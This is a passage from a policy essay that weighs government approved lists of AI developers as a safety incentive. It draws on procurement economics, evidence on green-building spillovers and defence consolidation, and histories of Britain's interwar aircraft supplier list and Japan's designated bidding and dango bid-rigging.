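The last assumption strongly affects how much a developer will spend on safety. If the developer with $100 million in profit faces a 50% chance of removal each year when careless and a 10% chance when careful, the most it will spend falls from $82 million to about $65 million, because safety no longer guarantees its place. Doubts about the list's survival also lower the limit. If careful firms are otherwise secure but there is a 25% chance each year that a new government scraps the list, the limit is about $51 million.

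Slow reviews weaken the incentive too. If the government can remove a firm only once every three years, a firm that lapses saves three years of safety costs before it is removed, and the limit falls from $82 million to about $57 million a year. Calzolari and Spagnolo recommended shorter contracts for this reason. They cited research which found that shorter contracts led British train companies to make more discretionary investment, even though one might expect companies to invest more when they are sure of staying.

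### Is the government a large enough customer?

Public announcements about AI contracts usually give the ceiling, the most that the government may spend, which can be far more than it has committed. In June 2025 the US Defense Department announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, and a month later it announced agreements with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and xAI. The department committed only about $2 million when it signed OpenAI's agreement, though it could add more later.

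OpenAI's revenue was then running at about $10 billion a year. The full ceiling, if spent within a year, would have equalled 2% of that, and the initial commitment 0.02%.

Revenue also overstates what a developer would lose, since serving the government costs money. Suppose OpenAI kept 30% of its Pentagon revenue as profit before safety costs. If the department spent the whole $200 million in a year, the profit would be $60 million, which would support up to $49 million of safety spending at a q of 0.5. The $2 million would support about $500,000.

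The theory depends on listed firms earning rents, so the civilian agencies' OneGov deals are a problem for it. The government bargained those rents away, paying $1 or less even though it had only a few leading developers to choose from.

The agencies' future business could be worth much more. Geoffrey Sage, a division director in NASA's procurement office, called AI a "necessity", according to FedScoop, which suggests that agencies would keep buying at higher prices. If they eventually paid $10 a month for each of the roughly 3.4 million people the OneGov deals reach, developers would together receive about $408 million a year. To earn the $300 million in the example, they would have to keep nearly three-quarters of that as profit before safety costs. Such a margin is conceivable for software but doubtful for AI, because every answer uses computing power.

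A removed developer might also replace some of the lost profit. If it is short of computing power, it can use the capacity that served the government for private customers and lose only the difference in profit. Klein and Leffler distinguished between costs that a firm can recover elsewhere and costs that it can't. A developer can't recover the money it spent on obtaining security clearances or adapting its product to government systems, so those investments give it more reason to stay on the list.

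Delaying a release may be the most expensive safety measure. If a new model would bring in $100 million of extra profit a month, postponing it by two months costs $200 million, more than any firm in the table would spend. Government business alone probably couldn't persuade a developer to accept such a delay, but it could still pay for better tests or more safety staff. It could also change a developer's decision when the case is close, because lawsuits, private customers and its own fears already give the developer reasons to be careful.

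### Contractors and private customers

A developer removed from the list could lose more than its own government contracts. If the list also covers the models inside contractors' products, Birch would lose its sales to Dogwood for government work too. A large contractor might use the approved model throughout the company to avoid running two systems. If Birch earned $100 million a year from agencies and another $50 million through contractors, extending the list to contractors' products would raise the most it would spend on safety at a q of 0.5 from $82 million to about $123 million.

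Private customers with no government contracts might also follow the list. They bring developers so much more revenue than the government does that even a weak effect would matter. If customers who provide 3% of a developer's $10 billion in annual revenue left after its removal from the list, it would lose $300 million a year, more than the ceiling of a Pentagon agreement.

There is some evidence that private buyers follow public ones. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a private certification scheme. They examined whether private developers in those cities also began to use LEED, although the rules didn't apply to them. They excluded seven cities that had imposed green rules on private builders too.

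Simcoe and Toffel compared 26 cities that adopted such a policy by 2008 with 180 similar cities that didn't. They matched cities on population and, as a measure of environmental tastes, the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses. Cities with a policy gained about two more private LEED registrations a year than those without, an increase of roughly 30%. In neighbouring cities without a policy, private registrations were about 12% higher than in matched cities elsewhere. This is useful evidence because a city with a policy may also have quietly given green projects faster permits, which could explain the rise there but not in neighbouring cities.

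The evidence is weaker when the comparison follows the same cities over time. Private registrations still grew faster after a city adopted a policy, but the difference was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. The result for neighbouring cities was significant. Since the cities chose to adopt these policies, differences between cities that the matching missed may also have contributed to the results.

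The policies seem to have worked partly by creating a supply of experts. Developers were reluctant to try LEED without trained architects and builders, who didn't want to train until they had customers. The cities became the first customers through their own buildings. The number of accredited professionals rose by about 22% in cities with a policy, although that estimate is less certain. The policies were no more effective in greener cities, which counts against the idea that they simply drew attention to LEED among people who already cared.

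If governments required independent safety evaluations of AI, more people might likewise train as evaluators, and banks and hospitals could then hire them too. Standards for AI safety are still new, as LEED was then, so an early push from government could have a large effect.

AI is a worse candidate in other respects. Governments accounted for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, a far larger share than the early Pentagon agreement represented for OpenAI. LEED buildings rented for about 3% to 5% more, so private developers profited from copying the government. A company that chooses a safer AI model may protect strangers without gaining anything itself. Simcoe and Toffel advised caution in applying their results where the government buys little, private buyers benefit little or standards are already mature.

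Their study also counted buildings whose developers had registered an intent to seek certification, and did not measure how much energy the finished buildings used. LEED gave points mostly for design features, and the evidence on whether certified buildings cost less to run was mixed. Private buyers of AI could likewise copy the government's list without learning whether the listed models caused less harm.

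A single pass mark can even hold back the best performers. Simcoe and Toffel noted that when a procurement rule sharply separates green products from others, suppliers may do just enough to qualify, including some that would otherwise have done better. An AI developer with a secure place on the list would have the same reason to stop at the pass mark. Governments might avoid this by following Toyota, which gives its best suppliers larger orders. Listed developers would then gain from being safer than the list requires.

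## How could a short list protect the firms already on it?

Critics of approved lists agree with supporters that a place on a short list is worth money. But a firm can protect its place by keeping rivals out as well as by being safe, and keeping rivals out may be cheaper. Much of this protection is unplanned. The cost of an examination, the wait for one, and agencies' habit of buying from firms they have already used all put firms trying to join the list at a disadvantage.

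### The cost of getting on the list

Qualification costs a small firm almost as much as a large one, because both must document their procedures, prepare their systems for inspection and answer the auditors' questions. The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake* lists very high compliance costs and the expertise needed to deal with the contracting bureaucracy as barriers to newcomers in defence.

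Take Cedar, the twelve-person company from the earlier example, and Birch, the frontier developer. Suppose the first examination costs $2 million and staying on the list costs $500,000 in each of the next two years. If approved, Cedar would sell $4 million a year to public bodies and Birch $200 million. Both pay for the first examination even if they fail it. (All the figures are invented.)

| Over three years | Cedar | Birch |
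|---|---|---|
| Public sales if approved | $12 million | $600 million |
| Qualification cost if approved | $3 million | $3 million |
| Cost as a share of sales | 25% | 0.5% |
| Chance of approval | 40% | 90% |
| Expected public sales | $4.8 million | $540 million |
| Expected qualification cost | $2.4 million | $2.9 million |
| Expected cost as a share of expected sales | 50% | 0.5% |

If Cedar keeps 30% of its sales as profit before these costs, it can expect to earn about $1.4 million by spending $2.4 million, so it won't apply. The agency then can't tell from the list whether Cedar's model was unsafe or its market was too small. Examining Birch would probably cost more, since Birch has more staff and more models. But even at ten times the cost, the examination would take only 5% of Birch's sales.

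Supporters would point out that a firm that has spent money to qualify stands to lose it by misbehaving, but $3 million is far too little to keep a company of Birch's size honest. A flat fee can be high enough to exclude Cedar and still give Birch almost nothing to lose.

Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms about selling to the US Defense Department. They saw the department as an attractive customer despite its contract law and buying practices, which Bowne ranked among the biggest obstacles. They preferred flexible contracts that were negotiated with the customer and awarded quickly. A long examination before any contract would be even further from what they wanted, although Bowne asked about the existing rules and not about a safety list.

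### Experience that only incumbents have

Buyers sensibly prefer firms that have done similar work well. US law has generally required agencies to consider past performance when they negotiate larger purchases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the “Past Performance” of Federal Contractors* (2015). If agencies count only government work, though, a firm that has never had a government contract can't win one.

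US senators worried about this and asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate. *Past performance and entry in procurement* (Butler, Carbone and colleagues, 2020) recounts that in 2011 the office examined dozens of purchases and found only one in which the bidders lacked relevant past performance. Firms without a record may have stopped bidding, or most firms may be able to find something relevant to show. The office did not reach a clear conclusion.

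A safety list could create the same circular problem. A rule might require two years of incident reports from government users, because such reports are better evidence than promises, but only firms already supplying the government would have them. Cedar could offer reports from private customers, but the examiners would have to decide whether a model's record of answering questions for a furniture shop is evidence of how it would behave in a benefits agency.

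A newcomer can sometimes get in by selling below cost until it has a record. Butler and colleagues trace this idea to Klein and Leffler's theory of trust, but add that small firms may be unable to borrow enough to survive the years of losses. Large developers have offered federal agencies $1 deals, which Cedar would struggle to match for long.

### Waiting for an examiner

Approval also takes examiners' time, and few people can evaluate frontier models well. If an office can carry out ten full examinations a year and four incumbents each release two new models a year, only two examinations are left for entrants. With six entrants applying each year, four are still waiting after the first year, and the next firm to apply will wait about two years. A year later, the wait is about four years.

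The office would probably examine the incumbents' models first, because agencies already use them and may need the new versions to fix security faults, whereas nobody in government yet depends on Cedar. If each incumbent released three models a year, their twelve examinations would exceed the office's capacity. Entrants would get none, so the incumbents would have closed the list just by improving their products.

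New AI companies may not survive a two-year wait for an examination. They have to show their investors sales, and their models will be out of date by the time the examiners reach them.

### Who writes the criteria?

To write a good safety standard for frontier models, officials need help from the people who build them, and those people mostly work for the companies that will be on the list. They will tend to recommend their own companies' practices, often because they sincerely believe in them. A rule could require a safety team on call day and night, or a particular method of training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Incumbents would already comply, but an entrant with a better method wouldn't qualify until the rule was changed, and the incumbents would have no reason to ask for the change.

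Companies don't always lobby for narrower rules. Nvidia defended open models, but it makes money when more people run models on its chips, so it gains from having more developers. A developer already on the list has no similar reason to want others added.

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) is the best study of what happens when a government describes its needs too narrowly. It examines the US Air Force's research awards to small businesses. In conventional competitions, the Air Force asked for something specific, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. It used the same review process for both.

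Howell and colleagues compared firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly missed one, because winners as a whole were probably better firms to begin with. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available money determined the cutoff, so firms just above and just below it should closely resemble each other. If they later fare differently, the award is the likely reason. The main sample contained 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme before.

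Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of later getting a defence contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, compared with a whole-sample average of about 17%. It raised the chance of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points and of attracting venture capital by about 12 points. A conventional award had no positive effect on any of these, although it was worth about $150,000 and an open award only $50,000. A conventional award did seem to increase the chance of winning more awards from the same programme. Critics expect this pattern, with firms becoming skilled at meeting one customer's requirements and then depending on its awards. But that result was only weakly significant, and the estimate was smaller in a larger sample.

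The open competitions attracted somewhat different firms, with more from places like Silicon Valley. One was Anduril, a weapons start-up. Its first government contract was an open award in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had gone on to win at least $756 million in military contracts. But the difference in applicants doesn't seem to explain the results. Among the 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one, Howell and colleagues found that an open award still raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points.

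Neither kind of competition used an approved list, and the programme was buying new ideas, which firms need more freedom to propose than they need to meet a safety requirement. A government can let firms propose any product and still require that it not help anyone build a weapon. The study is most relevant to how a safety rule is written. A rule that prescribes a method resembles the conventional competitions, while one that sets a result and lets firms decide how to reach it is closer to the open ones. Howell and colleagues measured contracts, investment and patents, so they couldn't tell whether open competition produced safer technology.

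### Trusted suppliers and favourites

Officials have to use judgement even when the criteria are well written, and the more discretion they have, the more easily they can favour a firm they know. Under Japan's designated bidding system, officials used their judgement to choose which firms to invite. Research from Italy and Hungary suggests that giving officials more discretion can have quite different results.

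Italian public works above a certain value had to go to an open auction, while below it buyers could more easily restrict bidding to firms they invited. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018), in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, compared projects above and below that threshold. Discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly, but the projects' observable results were no worse and may have been better.

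Hungary stopped requiring open auctions for contracts below a certain expected value. Szucs (2023), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that the resulting discretion raised prices and led agencies to choose less productive contractors. Agencies also set the expected value of contracts low enough to avoid auctions.

In Italy, repeated winning was consistent with buyers rewarding suppliers they had learned to trust, which is how supporters hope an approved list will work. In Hungary, buyers seem to have used their freedom partly for other purposes. A government that sees the same three developers on its list every year can't tell from the list whether they have earned its trust or stay there for other reasons. It would need to know how they performed, and safety performance is harder to observe than the price of a road.

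### When a supplier becomes too hard to remove

Leaving an incumbent costs an agency money because staff have learned the incumbent's tools and engineers have connected them to the agency's records. If the benefits agency pays Alder $1 million a year and moving to Cedar would cost $600,000, Cedar would have to charge $200,000 (20%) less a year over a three-year contract for the agency to break even. On a one-year contract it would have to charge 60% less, unless the agency expected to keep Cedar for longer. The short contracts that supporters favour would therefore make it harder for an entrant to offset the cost of switching.

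Switching costs exist even without a list, but a list makes them more serious because it leaves fewer firms to switch to. Switching costs also weaken the threat of removing a firm from the list.

Suppose officials learn that Birch, an approved developer, has cut its safety testing, and they expect $100 million of harm if they keep it on the list for another year. In the list's first year, replacing Birch would cost agencies $20 million, so removing it is worthwhile. Five years later, Birch's model handles claims, correspondence and fraud checks in dozens of agencies, and replacing it would cost $300 million. Officials who compared the two sums would keep it. Birch can work this out too. Its place on the list is now more profitable, but it has almost no chance of losing that place, so it has little reason to spend on safety.

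Real officials may be even more reluctant than this to remove Birch. Everyone will know whom to blame if benefit payments stop as a result, whereas few people will connect a decision to keep Birch with a crime its model assists abroad. Birch can also deliberately deepen the dependence by offering free tools that work only with its own model.

American defence buying shows how dependent a government can become on a few suppliers. The Pentagon went from 51 aerospace and defence prime contractors in the 1990s to five, and three sources supply 90% of its missiles, according to OODA Loop's *Department of Defense Acknowledges that Contractor Consolidation has Created a National Security Risk* (2022). A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argued that when one contractor runs an entire programme without a viable competitor, the government inevitably buys from it without competition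 and loses its bargaining power.

No approved list caused the consolidation of defence contractors. At a 1993 dinner later called the "last supper", the deputy defence secretary, William Perry, urged contractors to merge because budgets were about to fall. Many people blame that dinner for the mergers, but *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) disputes the idea that they would not have happened without the Pentagon's policy. If the paper is right, governments should expect a short list of approved AI developers to get shorter even if no official decides that it should. Six developers, for example, could merge into three.

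Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, measured how the defence mergers affected government purchasing. They sorted about 4.3 million contract records from 1985 to 2001 into 97 product markets, such as guided missiles or medical services. The same merger could transform a market where both firms had been large and barely affect another. They used these differences to separate the effect of the mergers from other changes over the period.

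Mergers made government buying less competitive. If two firms with 10% of a market each had merged, the share of spending awarded without competition or after a single bid would have risen by about 7 percentage points. The share spent through cost-plus contracts would have risen by about 5 points. Under these contracts, the government covers the contractor's costs and pays a fee on top, so it bears more of the risk that a project becomes expensive.

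Yet Carril and Duggan found no significant increase in what the government paid, which counts against the critics' expectation that firms with fewer rivals would charge more. The contract records don't show how many units the government bought, so total spending is a poor guide to prices. But a separate comparison of major weapons programmes, which have better cost data, also found almost no effect. Carril and Duggan think the government's power as the main or only customer kept prices down, since a missile maker that overcharges the Pentagon has few other buyers.

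The government probably has less protection against a powerful AI incumbent than it had against defence contractors, because a threat to buy less would have little effect on a developer with plenty of other buyers. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, for example, was tiny compared with its revenue. But the private market also makes potential replacements more likely to survive in AI than in defence. A developer that fails to get on the list can rely on its other customers and apply again, whereas a maker of fighter jets that loses its only customer may close. Their survival helps the government only if it can afford to switch to them.

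Price is also a limited test of entrenchment, because an incumbent that feels secure could spend less on safety instead of raising its price. Howell and colleagues found that the quality of the big defence contractors' innovation fell relative to the private sector's as the industry consolidated, even though the contractors' profits and assets grew. They don't claim that consolidation caused the decline, but their finding shows that reasonable costs don't prove that a buyer is being served well.

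### Many agencies on the same few models

A short list also means that many agencies depend on the same models, so one fault can affect all of them at once. If twelve agencies each use a different model, and each model has an independent 2% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year, the chance that four or more agencies are hit in the same year is about 1 in 14,000. If the agencies instead share three such models, with four agencies on each, that chance is about 1 in 17.

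In both cases, an average of about one agency is hit every four years, but agencies that share a model fail together. An agency whose chatbot fails can borrow staff from another agency or send people to a telephone line, which is much harder when four agencies fail on the same morning. An attacker who finds a way to manipulate one of the three models can also use it against every agency that relies on that model.

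A good list would reduce the chance of a fault. If approved models failed 0.5% of the time instead of 2%, the average number of agencies hit would fall by three-quarters. But the chance of at least four being hit in one year would be about 1 in 67, still far higher than with twelve unrelated models, so a government has to choose between fewer failures and smaller ones.

The example exaggerates the benefit of variety, because developers train different models on much of the same text and with similar methods, and a trick that fools one sometimes fools others. Even without a list, agencies may crowd onto a few popular models, as the $1 deals encouraged them to do. A list would make that crowding harder to undo, because agencies could not buy models that weren't on it.

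### Can a buyer reward good records without shutting out newcomers?

The critics' case is weaker against systems that reward good performance while still letting newcomers compete. An Italian utility company tried this when it began to score its contractors' past work and announced that the scores would count, along with price, in future auctions. In *Contractors' Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini report that compliance across the 136 items the company scored rose from 25% to 80%.

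Every supplier improved, so the system didn't just pick out and reward a few favourites. According to Butler and colleagues, an earlier version of the study found that quality rose without the company paying higher prices. But suppliers improved more on the items that carried more weight. AI developers would presumably also work hardest on whatever earned the most points, which is useful only if the points reflect real safety.

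Butler and colleagues tested the effect on newcomers directly, in a laboratory in Rome where 243 participants played firms bidding for contracts in groups of three. The winner of each auction chose whether to deliver low quality or high quality, which cost more. Two incumbents competed in three auctions in a row. The third player had lower costs than the incumbents for low-quality work, and could either enter the last auction or stay out and collect a fixed payment.

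In one version of the game, past quality made no difference. In the other three, an incumbent that had just delivered high quality received double its bid if it won the next auction, so it could afford to bid lower than its rivals. A winning newcomer, which had no record, received its bid in one of these versions, one and a half times its bid in another, and double its bid in the third, as if it had a bad, average or perfect record.

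In the first auction, about 80% of winners delivered high quality when good work was rewarded, compared with 18% when it was not. Newcomers who started with an average or perfect score entered 8 to 10 percentage points more often than in the game without rewards. Those who started with the worst score entered less often, although the drop was small enough to be due to chance. The average starting score raised the buyer's total payments by about 5%, which could also be due to chance, and the perfect score raised them by about 12%.

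So the harm to newcomers came from treating no record as a bad record, which a buyer can avoid. Even in the harshest version of the game, a newcomer could still win with a low enough bid, but a firm that isn't on an approved list can't bid at all. The newcomers in Rome also didn't have to pay to qualify or wait for an examiner, and those barriers would probably trouble Cedar most.

Giving newcomers a good score before they have earned it raises a further problem for AI safety. Newcomers could enter the game only in the third auction. The game ended there, so the winner had nothing to gain from delivering high quality, and quality fell sharply. The experiment therefore shows that a generous starting score brings in more firms, but not that those firms do good work. A poor choice in the game left the buyer with a low-quality product, whereas a poor choice of a powerful AI model could seriously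 harm people who had no part in the purchase. A government would have good reason to test the model before giving its maker a good starting score.

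## What happened when Britain and Japan bought from closed lists of firms?

For many years, Britain's Air Ministry and Japan's public works offices bought from firms that officials had chosen beforehand. Between the two world wars, the British list helped keep aircraft makers in business for a future war, while separate tests checked whether their aircraft were fit to fly. In Japan, officials invited builders to bid for each job, and the invited firms often agreed among themselves who would win and at what price.

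### Why Britain kept a list of aircraft makers

British factories were building about 2,500 aircraft a month in 1918. Orders collapsed after the war, and some well-known makers closed. The Air Ministry, which bought for the Royal Air Force (RAF), wanted to keep enough makers in business to expand production quickly if another war came. During the 1920s it divided its design contracts among 14 makers of airframes (aircraft without their engines), according to Ritchie, in *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41*. Eleven of them depended wholly or mainly on the ministry for their survival. The ministry also hoped that rivalry among so many firms would improve designs and keep prices down. By 1935 there were 15 aircraft firms on what a minister called the "regular list", according to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament.

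Some officials thought there were too many firms. With fewer firms and fewer types of aircraft, each firm could build in larger batches. In 1924 and again in 1925, Sir Geoffrey Salmond, who was responsible for supply, refused to cut the number of firms because he feared that a small group would combine to raise prices. He came to expect savings of up to a third on each aircraft and changed his mind in 1926, but the head of the RAF, Sir Hugh Trenchard, judged the plan too ambitious.

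Supporting so many firms cost money. When the ministry was buying the Siskin fighter, one firm, almost certainly Vickers, offered to build all of them for £1,650 each. The ministry refused and split the work among four firms at a higher price, partly to keep them in business and partly to teach them to build in metal.

A firm's share of the work could still vary widely. According to Hansard, Sir Philip Sassoon, a junior air minister, told MPs that orders depended mainly on the technical efficiency of the competing aircraft. Gloster received £314,000 from the ministry in 1926 and £80,000 in 1930. Three of the 14 firms did almost no production work.

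The engine maker Napier stayed on the ministry's list but lost its business. In the 1920s it earned about twice as much from the ministry as any of its three rivals. The ministry asked it to develop an engine similar to an advanced American one, but Napier declined. Rolls-Royce took on the work, and the resulting Kestrel engine made it one of the country's two leading suppliers of military engines. Napier made a loss in 1933 and had almost no work by the time rearmament began. The ministry could punish a complacent supplier this way because another capable firm was already available.

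Britain's Air Ministry was reluctant to let aircraft firms go out of business. Sir Robert McLean, who ran Vickers' aviation business, studied the aircraft maker Supermarine in 1928, when Vickers was considering buying it. He wrote that such firms made very large profits when their designs succeeded, and that when they failed it was "still the policy of the Air Ministry to keep them alive". In 1923 Supermarine had made a profit of £58,000 on capital of about £37,000. Supporters of approved lists expect this kind of profit to make a firm careful, but only if the firm can lose its place on the list.

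### Getting in, and living outside

In 1935 an MP asked whether the ministry would approve more aircraft firms now that the RAF was expanding. Sir Philip Cunliffe-Lister, the air minister, saw no need. He said he would certainly consider an unlisted firm that submitted "designs of great value", but he did not name a standard such a firm could work towards.

The rules for engines were a little clearer. Hansard (1936) records that the ministry normally bought engines from four firms, all of which had supplied it since 1920. The ministry said it would add another good firm if its engine suited the approved types of aircraft and it could make enough engines in time. But the choice of engine depended mainly on the choice of aircraft and on the firm that designed it. An entrant therefore had to persuade an aircraft maker to design around an engine that the RAF had never bought, and few aircraft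 makers would have wanted to take that risk. Sassoon said other manufacturers could help most by working as subcontractors on the aircraft and engines already in the programme.

Firms that left the industry rarely got back in. In 1919 the directors of Sopwith, the most famous wartime maker, considered giving up aircraft but concluded that they could never return if they did. Ritchie found that of the firms that left in the 1920s, only English Electric re-entered during the Second World War. Some weaker firms, such as Short and Boulton Paul, used income from other business to keep their aircraft design work going until the RAF needed them.

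De Havilland prospered without the ministry's patronage by building cheap, light aircraft for private flyers, including 1,762 of its Moths in Britain alone. In the early 1930s its sales averaged about £500,000 a year, compared with £580,000 for Vickers' aviation business, which sold only to the military. It later became one of the most important wartime producers and designed the Mosquito, which Ritchie calls probably the most successful fighter-bomber of the war. The ministry got a first-rate supplier partly because a private market had let the firm grow.

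### The quarrel over competition and profits

The ministry learned in 1931 how much it could save by making listed firms compete on price. It had paid Hawker £3,160 for each Hart bomber in the first production contract. When it needed more Harts than Hawker could build, it invited other firms to bid on building Hawker's design. The industry's trade association objected, at Hawker's urging, according to the ministry. Hawker cut its own price to £2,300, but Vickers won with a bid of £1,800, and the price fell to £1,475 in later contracts. Sir Christopher Bullock, the ministry's senior civil servant, estimated that the competition had saved the public about £1 million, directly and indirectly.

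Low prices made it harder to keep the industry healthy. Profits at Armstrong Whitworth, which also built Harts, fell by 78% between 1931 and 1932, and the company then lost money for three years. Hawker bought Gloster in 1934 and merged with Armstrong Whitworth's parent group in 1935. Ritchie can't be certain that the price disputes caused these mergers, but he thinks Hawker's directors had concluded that the industry would never bargain effectively while divided. The new group then approached Vickers, which also owned Supermarine. Salmond had kept the list long to prevent this kind of combination. A full merger would have put seven of the most important firms under one holding company, but Vickers rejected the idea.

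In 1935 Mr Paling, an MP, suggested that the firms had something like a monopoly. Cunliffe-Lister replied that there was competition because 15 firms were on the list, and added that the firms had agreed to open their books. Paling asked how there could be competition when the ministry had awarded only 6% of the previous year's contracts competitively and expected less than 15% in the current year. Cunliffe-Lister accepted that only some contracts could be strictly competitive, but said the ministry could judge a fair price from past work and past prices. The two men meant different things by competition. Firms competed hard to have their designs chosen, but for most contracts they did not have to underbid anyone.

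Rearmament soon removed most of the remaining price competition, because the ministry needed everything the firms could make. In 1936 the ministry and the trade association settled on general terms, known as the McLintock Agreement after the accountant who negotiated for the firms. The two sides could fix a price in advance, or set a maximum price and share any savings. Until they agreed on a price, the ministry paid the firm's actual costs plus a profit.

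Firms preferred fixed prices once they had solved their early production problems, because they could keep whatever they saved. Handley Page earned an extra £100,000 on 500 Hampden bombers because the ministry had set the price about 2% too high. Ritchie thinks the state also gained, since the firm had a reason to build faster and waste less. But he considers the agreement, as revised in 1938, too generous to the industry. The trade association's solicitor wrote that McLintock "really did his very best for us". In 1939 a second agreement reduced the rate of profit as a firm's sales grew, and the government added a tax on armaments profits. Both sides abandoned the agreement in 1941.

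### How good were the aircraft?

Critics of British industry have a low opinion of the firms the ministry had supported. The historian Correlli Barnett, whose account Ritchie disputes, argued that wartime aircraft production suffered from the same structural weaknesses that later held back the whole economy.

Ritchie agrees that British airframes had fallen behind by the mid-1930s. American all-metal monoplanes entered service in 1933, when the first British ones were still being designed. He attributes much of the delay to the customer. The RAF dominated the British market, and for years biplanes often met its requirements better than monoplanes did. American makers were competing to sell to airlines, which wanted fast aircraft that were cheap to run. The ministry's procedures were also slow, accounting for 43 of the 96 months it could take to develop a new bomber.

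The firms caught up quickly once they tried. Vickers sent a team to the United States in 1934 and scrapped two years of work on a bomber when the team returned. The replacement, the Wellington, went into production four years later and carried four and a half times the bomb load the ministry had originally specified. Aircraft output rose rapidly after 1938, and Ritchie judges that the industry was no less experienced in production than its foreign counterparts.

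Experience did matter when war came. The government relied largely on car and locomotive makers to expand tank production. *Government and Industry*, a chapter of Britain's official history of war production, reports that these firms had everything to learn and that the first three or four years brought serious difficulties. This supports the case for keeping specialist firms in work. It is less clear whether Britain needed to support 14 of them, because a few strong firms did most of the important wartime work, and de Havilland had prospered without the ministry's help.

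### Who checked that the aircraft were fit to fly?

The ministry still tested aircraft from firms on its list. The development timetable for a new bomber included 13 months of official tests at Martlesham Heath, an airfield in eastern England. From 1926 the ministry also tried new aircraft in squadrons for a year before placing larger orders. It had a director of aircraft inspection, and it would supervise the official tests of any engine built in Britain, even if the maker was not one of its four usual suppliers.

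The tests and the list therefore served different purposes. A listed firm's aircraft could fail the tests, and an unlisted firm's engine could pass them without winning an order. The list may have helped safety indirectly by keeping experienced engineers in work, but Ritchie's history is about production and does not compare accident rates, so it provides no evidence that closing the market made flying safer.

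### Insiders and outsiders in the naval industry

A firm could also gain an advantage by having its people advise the government. In *Planning and Profits*, Miller (2015) studied the firms that built British warships in the same period. A small group of industrialists led by Lord Weir advised the committees that planned how industry would supply a war. They saw secret information about those plans and later influenced policy directly. Miller considers their advice honest and thoughtful, but finds that they used what they learned to build a business empire at a fraction of the normal cost.

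Warship builders without this influence still received naval orders. When orders were scarce in the 1920s, they protected themselves from ruin by forming a ring, a secret agreement among competitors to fix prices. By the 1930s, in Miller's view, the ring had become one of the most sophisticated profiteering groups of its day. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, didn't shut it down until 1941. So firms with and without influence both found ways to profit at the public's expense.

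The government had good reasons to consult people like Weir. As its adviser on aircraft in 1935, he saw that the Air Ministry's procedures let officials put off choosing an aircraft until the choice was almost automatic, and by then the aircraft was out of date. Governments writing safety rules for AI will also need advice from people at frontier developers. If those advisers learn next year's test requirements six months before anyone else, their companies can prepare while a firm like Cedar, the small developer from the earlier example, still has to guess what the requirements will be. Governments could reduce this advantage by publishing what they tell their advisers.

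### Japan's invited bidders

*A Statistic Research on Changes in the Number of Bidders* (Iwamatsu and Endo, 2023) reports that, under Japan's designated bidding, officials commonly invited ten firms to bid for each public works contract because the law required at least ten.

*Effects of Transparency in Procurement Practices on Government Expenditure* (Ohashi, 2008) describes how Mie, a prefecture in central Japan, combined these invitations with two other restrictions. The government rated each builder on factors such as its finances, engineers and past work, and the rating determined the size of contract it could bid for. The government also divided the prefecture into 11 districts and let each firm bid only in the district where it had its headquarters. For smaller contracts, officials then picked the bidders from the remaining firms and did not have to explain their choices.

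Builders across Japan used *dango*, an arrangement in which the bidders agree beforehand who will win and the others submit higher bids to make the contest look real. Any member can break the agreement by bidding low and taking the job. Officials who choose which firms to invite can prevent this by leaving the cheat out of later contests, and Ohashi suspects that some did so in return for bribes. *KANSEI-DANGO and Antimonopoly Law in Japan* describes other cases in which officials took part more openly, by setting yearly targets for each firm's share of the work, suggesting the winner or leaking the secret ceiling price.

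ENR's *Investigators Unravel Japan's Largest Bid Rigging Scheme* describes two rings of bridge builders, one of 17 major companies and one of 30 smaller contractors. Many public buyers classified the companies the same way when deciding who could bid for difficult projects. Within each ring, a powerful executive divided up the year's contracts according to each company's size and past work.

The economist John McMillan estimated in 1990 that dango raised prices by 16% to 33% (Los Angeles Times, 1993). Industry officials replied that open competition would wipe out thousands of small firms. The penalties for rigging bids were light. After investigators uncovered a ring of 140 contractors at a US naval base in Yokosuka, the Construction Ministry barred 104 of them from bidding on public works for one to two months (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The case covered about three years of contracts.

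Bidding rings were vulnerable to firms outside them. *Collusion in Repeated Procurement Auction* (Ishii, 2007) studied road paving auctions in Ibaraki, a city near Osaka, and found that price wars sometimes broke out when firms that may have been outside the ring took part.

### What happened when Japan opened the bidding?

In mid-2002, Mie stopped choosing the bidders for contracts worth up to 70 million yen, then a little over half a million dollars. Any firm that met published financial and technical requirements could now bid, provided it had the right rating and came from the right district. Ohashi compared the same kinds of contract before and after the change, using bids from May 2001 to March 2004.

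The average number of bidders rose from 8.9 to 15.8. Winning bids had been about 4% higher under the old system, relative to the government's ceiling price. The contracts and bidders might have differed between the two periods, so Ohashi adjusted for the type of work, the firm's distance from the site and how busy it already was. His working paper estimated the saving at no more than 3%. The published version, Ohashi (2009), used a stronger method, comparing the change in contracts affected by the reform with the change in unaffected contracts, and found a saving of up to 8%.

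Even 8% is only half of McMillan's lowest estimate of what dango cost, and Ohashi concluded that the reform had not made procurement efficient. The working paper suggests that the rings became weaker but survived. Bids were no lower in auctions with more bidders, as one would expect if the bidders had agreed on prices. The district rule was still in force, so the same local firms kept meeting in auctions without fear of outside rivals. This evidence of collusion is only statistical, and no authority had accused these firms of anything.

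Mie awarded contracts on price and tried to prevent shoddy work by rejecting bids below a secret minimum. Ohashi's data cover the bids but not the finished roads and bridges, so they can't rule out that some of the saving came from lower quality. The lack of data on quality would be a serious gap for a government concerned with safety.

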